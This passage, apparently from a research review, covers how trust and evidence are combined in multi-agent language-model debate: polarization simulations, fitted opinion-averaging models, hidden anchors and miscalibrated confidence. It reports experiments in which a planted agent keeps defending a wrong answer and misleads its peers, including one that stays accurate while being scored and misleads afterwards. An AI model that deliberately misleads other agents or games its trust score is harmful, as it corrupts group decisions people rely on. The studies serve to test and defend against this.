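| None, or very rare | Those who agree with them | Two opposed camps, unrelated to the labels |
| For their own label, in most agents | Their own label | Two opposed camps that match the labels |
| For their own label, strong but in fewer agents | Largely their own label | Differences that mostly don't follow the labels |
| For the other label, common | The other label | No consistent camps |

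The population divided even without any bias. In eight further runs with 400 agents, trust started out spread over the middle of its range and ended close to complete trust or complete distrust for nearly every pair. This happened even though the update rule is optimal for one learner listening to one noisy teacher.

The state in which trust matched the labels but opinions didn't was also stable. With b = 1 and half the agents biased, the average alignment between labels and opinions was 0.033 after 500 interactions per pair and 0.034 after a million. With b = 0.5 and every agent biased, the average was 0.597.

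Two features of the set-up make division easier. Initial trust levels were random and centred on neutral, so in about half of all relationships the listener started out inclined to believe the opposite of what it heard. Agents also never observed facts directly, so outside evidence could not correct a camp that was wrong. In smaller populations of 40, the researchers also tried making agents perceive slightly more agreement in every message, whoever sent it. When enough agents did so, trust spread and the population reached consensus. Making agents more suspicious instead led to general distrust.

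### Breaking the feedback or slowing it

Ann could break the loop by scoring sources on questions whose answers later become known. Suppose she is right 60% of the time, Bob is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then agree on only 58% of yes-or-no questions. Carol copies Ann's answers, so she always agrees with Ann but is right only 60% of the time. If Ann scored them by agreement, she would rank Carol above Bob, a mistake that scoring them against the known answers would correct.

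The evidence for this safeguard is partly theoretical. Eger (2018), in *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds*, analyses agents who discuss a series of topics by DeGroot averaging. After each topic, they learn the truth and add a fixed amount to the weight of everyone whose belief was close enough to it. If starting beliefs are unbiased, a large group eventually reaches a correct consensus on new topics. If some agents are systematically biased, they still gain weight whenever their beliefs happen to be close enough to the truth. The consensus then generally mixes biased and unbiased beliefs, and with enough biased agents it can be arbitrarily far from the truth.

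The timing of the score also matters, because after a discussion that ends in consensus, everyone holds the same belief and gets the same score, including those who contributed nothing. Scoring each agent's belief before the discussion avoids this. In the opinion test by Caticha and colleagues, the weight the language model gave the analyst had a correlation of 0.99 with the analyst's stated record, which adds some evidence that a language model can use such scores when it has them.

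Slower trust updates have less support. They protect a good source from losing much trust over one unwelcome report, but a long record already provides much of this protection. If Bob had 80 right reports and 20 wrong ones, his report of "unsafe" would lower Ann's trust by about 0.003, compared with 0.025 for his record of 8 and 2. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel's groups polarized even with trust updating switched off, so slower updates would only have delayed the polarization. In the study by Caticha and colleagues, agents already make smaller changes as they grow more certain, yet their populations still split.

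## Whether language-model agents update this way

Groups of language models now often work on a problem by exchanging answers over several rounds, a method called multi-agent debate. Each model reads the others' messages and writes a new one, without calculating weights or evidence counts. DeGroot's averaging or the two-step update rule might still describe the result, and a designer could also impose such a rule from outside.

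### Fitting averages to conversations

To fit a formula, researchers turn each message into a number and look for the weights that best predict the next round. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed an invented man called Noah, about whom the models should have no prior views. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to give a probability for each option in multiple-choice questions. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026), agents on random networks argued about climate change, vaccines and gun control.

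| Study | Language models | Agents | Length | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 20 rounds | Residual sums of 0.01–1.10 (DeGroot) and 0.11–1.65 (Friedkin–Johnsen) |
| Abedini and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B, Ministral-3-14B | 4–8 | 10 rounds | R² of 0.85–0.98 (Friedkin–Johnsen) |
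| Probine and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 3 | 30 | Posts at random times, grouped into time steps | Error in the mean opinion up to 88% lower with an added bias term |

In the conversations about Noah, agents gave their own previous opinion an average weight of 0.14 to 0.34 under DeGroot's model and 0.13 to 0.31 under the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Five equal weights would be 0.2 each, so the agents treated their own opinion much like anybody else's. The prompt encouraged this by instructing them to combine the others' messages with their own previous opinions.

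The small errors in some of these fits are weak evidence for averaging. Once agents agree, almost any set of weights predicts the next round equally well, so a group that agrees early is easy to fit. The individual weights also look unreliable. In a group with one agent of each model, DeepSeek V3's fitted weight on Qwen2.5 was 0.76 in the DeGroot version and zero in the Friedkin–Johnsen version, where the prompt also included each agent's first opinion.

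The R² values of Abedini and colleagues look stronger, and their model, when fitted to rounds 0 to 7, predicted rounds 8 to 10 with an R² of 0.77 to 0.97. But the researchers had told one agent in each group to keep defending a wrong answer and assigned the others fixed levels of stubbornness, so the conversations had the features that the Friedkin–Johnsen model assumes. They also note that beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might have done nearly as well.

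Probine and colleagues compared several possible influences within one formula:

x_i(t+1) = λ_self·x_i(t) + λ_neigh·(mean of neighbours' opinions) + λ_0·x_i(0) + λ_b·b.

The four weights sum to one, and b is a fixed opinion that all copies of a model share on a topic. Adding b improved the predictions far more than anything else. Including stubbornness about the starting opinion hardly helped, and neither did giving more weight to similar neighbours. The weight on b was between 0.17 and 0.37, the weight on neighbours was between 0.004 and 0.17, and the weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04.

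With a weight of this size, b largely determines where the conversation ends. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, b was 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1 and had a weight of 0.31, while the starting opinion had a weight of 0.02. Under the formula, if all 30 agents started at −1, they would settle at 0.57, on the opposite side of the question, though none had heard an argument for that side from anyone else. The researchers caution that b may also reflect the prompt and the method used to score the messages.

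These agents gave their own current opinion a weight of 0.60 to 0.70, far above the figures from the Noah conversations, but the two aren't comparable. Shorter time steps raise this weight because opinions have less time to change, and Probine and colleagues call its size an artefact of the time scale they chose. The difference in topics matters more, because models have learned views about vaccines but not about Noah. A fit that works for an invented person may therefore fail on a question that the training data covers.

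### Leaving the range of the starting beliefs

Another limitation of DeGroot's model is that averaging keeps every belief within the range of the starting beliefs, whatever the weights. The Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps beliefs within the same range, because it only adds each agent's own starting belief to the average.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real conversations break these limits. They arranged three agents in a ring, where each saw only the previous agent's answer, and asked them to diagnose one of 42 diseases from a list of symptoms. They ran 30 five-round conversations with each of three models. In one Llama 3.1 conversation, all three agents began with a probability of about 0.60 for the correct disease, COVID, and it rose to 0.93. At least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest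 starting value in 77% of the Llama conversations, 23% of the Qwen3 conversations and 27% of the gpt-oss conversations.

Their explanation is that each agent has a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling on its stated one:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α·(x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + β_i·(b_i − x_i(t)),

where j is the neighbour and b_i is the anchor. This resembles the shared bias b, except that every agent has its own. To test the idea, they fitted the formula to two runs of a case and predicted the changes in the third. For Llama, the anchor raised R² from about 0.05 to 0.44. For Qwen3, it made no real difference (0.08 against 0.10). For gpt-oss, it gave −0.94 against about 0.13 without it, which is much worse than predicting the average change every time. The anchor therefore has clear support from one model of the three.

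The high R² values from the multiple-choice conversations measured how well the formula predicted beliefs, and a belief that hardly moves is easy to predict. Pokharel and Dantu instead measured how well the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicted changes in belief. It explained only 30% to 37% of them, even on the data used for fitting.

Their argument rules out averaging probabilities but not cumulative fusion, which moved Ann and Bob from 0.8 to 0.971 in the earlier example. The projected probability mixes the base rate with the share of an agent's evidence that favours an answer. As evidence is added, that share stays within the range of the agents' starting shares, but the probability moves away from the base rate and towards the share. The shares and the base rate still limit the probability, but that limit can lie well outside the range of the starting probabilities.

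Cumulative fusion could reproduce the COVID run. With 42 diseases, the base rate is 1/42. If all of an agent's evidence favours COVID, a probability of 0.60 represents about 2.9 pieces of evidence. Three such agents who trust their neighbours at 0.87 would reach 0.93 after five rounds. This is only a consistency check, because a single run can't test a formula when two of its quantities can be chosen to fit that run. The other two operators, averaging and weighted fusion, fit worse because at partial trust they would have pulled the probability down towards 1/42.

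One way to tell an anchor from cumulative fusion is to ask an agent to reconsider its opinion without hearing from other agents. An anchored agent would keep moving towards its anchor, while an agent that only fuses opinions would stay where it was. Probine and colleagues came close to this test when they fitted a version of their formula with no influence from neighbours. It predicted opinions very well and was the most accurate version on several combinations of model and topic. This favours anchors, at least on topics where the models already hold views.

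Rising confidence is also not a reliable sign that a group is learning. Llama's beliefs moved the most in the diagnosis task, but its groups ended on the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models debate as adding evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion about drift. Its agents keep a count for each answer and add one whenever a neighbour gives that answer, which is cumulative fusion without discounting. The paper proves that the expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round. The conclusions differ because the agents send different things. Under the update rule, an agent with three favourable pieces of evidence, and so a probability of 0.8, sends only favourable evidence. In *Debate or Vote*, the same agent sends a single answer drawn at random, which is unfavourable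 one time in five. On average these answers keep the listener at 0.8, but the counts still grow, so any single debate can become fixed on a wrong answer.

Their experiments are consistent with this. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 77% on seven tests when they voted on their first answers, and at most 74% after debating. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72% and at most 70%. A single agent scored 72% with Qwen and 62% with Llama, so most of the gain over one agent came from having several answers. Both models are small and old by current standards, but any scheme for weighting neighbours should still beat voting.

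### Repeated reports

A single fusion step is easier to judge than a conversation because it can have an exact right answer. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right with probability 0.65. The prompt included this probability and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other.

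Starting from even odds, the probability of "yes" is 0.976 if all six reports say "yes" and are independent. If each source only repeats itself, the six reports count as two, and the probability is 0.775. If a source's reports are partly correlated, three that agree count as between one and three independent reports. For example, they count as 1.7 when the correlation between them is 0.3.

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. The rule itself produces almost exactly that much error, so both models must have been very close to the correct probability without the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 also lost accuracy on independent reports but gained a similar amount when the reports were copies. GPT-6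 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 independent cases, yet its answers improved.

Strong current models can therefore fuse reports well when someone tells them how reliable the reports are and how dependent they are on one another, but in a conversation nobody gives them this information. The studies of whole conversations mostly used older or smaller models, so the weights fitted in those studies may not apply to current ones.

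### Choosing whom to hear

Designers who want to improve a debate usually control which messages the models receive and leave unchanged how the models combine them. *Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to do this. After each round, its system, DEAR, scores how similar each pair of agents is in conclusions and reasoning, from 0 to 1. It treats each score as evidence for consulting the other agent and converts it into belief and uncertainty masses in the usual way, with a prior weight equal to the number of agents. A program trained by trial and error then uses these masses to decide which agents should read each other's answers. DEAR fuses the chosen agents' masses with Dempster's rule, and a second trained program uses the result to set how varied each model's next answer should be.

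The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four mathematics and four question-answering tests for Qwen3-8B, and on three of each for the other two models.

| Language model | Mathematics: ordinary debate | Mathematics: DEAR | Questions: ordinary debate | Questions: DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 | 72.3 | 65.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.3 | 62.6 | 61.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.1 | 58.4 | 72.0 | 78.7 |

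With Qwen3-8B, DEAR also beat majority voting, which scored 65.2 and 68.2, and it used about a third as much text as ordinary debate. Subjective logic may account for little of these gains. The similarities can add up to at most V − 1, so uncertainty never falls below one half, however closely the agents agree. Similarity also doesn't show which agents are right. Information about correctness comes from the training, which rewards the two programs when the group's final answer is correct. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, accuracy fell most without the trained choice of neighbours. Replacing Dempster's rule with a plain mean also lowered accuracy.

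Other systems rely on a track record or on signals inside the model. Zhou and colleagues trained models to use their advisers' past answers, and their method outperformed methods that ignore this history. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) bases trust on a model's attention, the internal weights it puts on different parts of its input.

### Errors in stated confidence

Many systems ask each agent how sure it is and use the reply as a weight. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), some show the confidence to the other agents, some have a central program weight answers by it, and others use it to decide whether to hold a debate. Wu and colleagues note that models often attach high confidence to wrong reasoning, even after attempts to calibrate them. In their comparison, the confidence-based system CortexDebate scored lower than ordinary debate on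 mathematics with Qwen3-8B (63.5 against 65.3) but higher on questions (67.2 against 65.5).

Discounting magnifies such errors. Suppose Carol answers "yes" with a stated confidence of 0.95, but her answers at that level are right only 70% of the time. If Ann believes the stated figure, she should use a discount factor of 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9. The correct factor is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. If Carol's answer is a flat "yes" with no uncertainty, the standard operator gives Ann 18 pieces of evidence with a factor of 0.9 and 1.33 with a factor of 0.4. An error of 0.25 in confidence therefore multiplies Carol's evidence by more than thirteen. Under cumulative fusion, she would outweigh thirteen independent neighbours who all answer "no" and correctly state a confidence of 0.7.

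If all agents overstate their confidence by the same factor, DeGroot weights proportional to confidence don't change, because they are normalized to sum to one. Discounting doesn't normalize, so every agent counts too much evidence. When agents repeat that evidence in each round, they repeat the exaggeration too.

Stated probabilities are also noisy proxies for what a model believes and sensitive to the wording of the prompt, according to *From Debate to Decision* (2026). When the paper's program can't read a reply, it assigns equal probabilities to all answers. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but an averaging rule would count each unreadable reply as a belief that all answers are equally likely. Recording a vacuous opinion instead would avoid this under cumulative or weighted fusion.

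### One agent that stays wrong

A single agent that never gives up a wrong answer can mislead a large part of a group. Abedini and colleagues took questions that the other agents all answered correctly without such an agent, and counted how many switched from the right answer to a wrong one when it was present. In groups of six, 33% switched when everyone heard everyone. In a star, where the outer agents heard only the central one, 65% switched when the wrong agent was at the centre and 24% when it was at the edge.

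The Friedkin–Johnsen model ranks these arrangements in the same order as the experiment. Suppose each ordinary agent's final belief is half its own starting belief and half the average of its neighbours' final beliefs. The wrong agent then determines 31% of the group's average belief when everyone is connected, 58% when it is at the centre and 23% when it is at the edge. These figures are close to the experiment's partly by luck, because the model measures shares of belief and the experiment counted changed answers. Larger groups were generally harder to mislead. Telling agents to hold firmer views usually helped too, but stubborn agents also resist good corrections.

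Trust weights gave better protection. The researchers scored each agent on ten questions with known answers, using the answers it gave before any discussion, and set its weight to the square of its accuracy. They printed the weight beside each of the agent's messages and told the agents reading them to rely on it. Across five models, the share of agents misled ranged from 9% to 49% without the weights and from 2% to 21% with them. A second scheme started every agent's weight at 0.5 and rescored agents on a random fifth of the questions. It helped four of the models, but with MiniMax-M2.5 the share misled rose from 10% to 16%. The researchers nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent.

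Fixed weights fail if an agent is accurate while its score is being set and misleading afterwards. In that case, the share of agents misled rose to between 46% and 95%, far above the level without weights. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose from 9% without weights to 95% with fixed weights, so agents were misled because of the weights when they would otherwise have resisted. When the scores kept being updated, the share fell to between 8% and 36%, which was better than having no weights for two of the models and worse for the other three.

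An agent also may not apply the trust weight it is shown. In their work on populations of language models, Liu and colleagues distinguish the messages a network shows an agent from the influence those messages have. A designer who assigns a trust of 0.3 would have to measure how far the agent's answers move before assuming that it used 0.3.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have run the full update rule on language models, with explicit uncertainty, trust discounting and fusion of opinions about the answer itself. DEAR represents uncertainty and fuses opinions, but those opinions are about which agent to consult, and it doesn't discount them by trust. The belief layer of Akbar and colleagues counts evidence but doesn't account for trust. *Belief Engine* (2026) imposes a fixed rule on debating models, with one setting for how readily an agent accepts arguments and another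 for how firmly it holds its prior view. It updates the logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim (the log-odds), which can be zero either because there is no evidence or because the evidence is evenly balanced.

Such a test would have to measure evidence as well as probability. Caticha and colleagues' method of adding contrary records until a model changes its answer could do this. Suppose two agents each start with three favourable pieces of evidence and half trust each other. After ten rounds of conversation, each reads eight unfavourable reports and adds them to its evidence. Their probability would then fall to 0.65 if they had used cumulative fusion, 0.31 if the conversation had left their evidence unchanged, and 0.11 if they had used averaging fusion.
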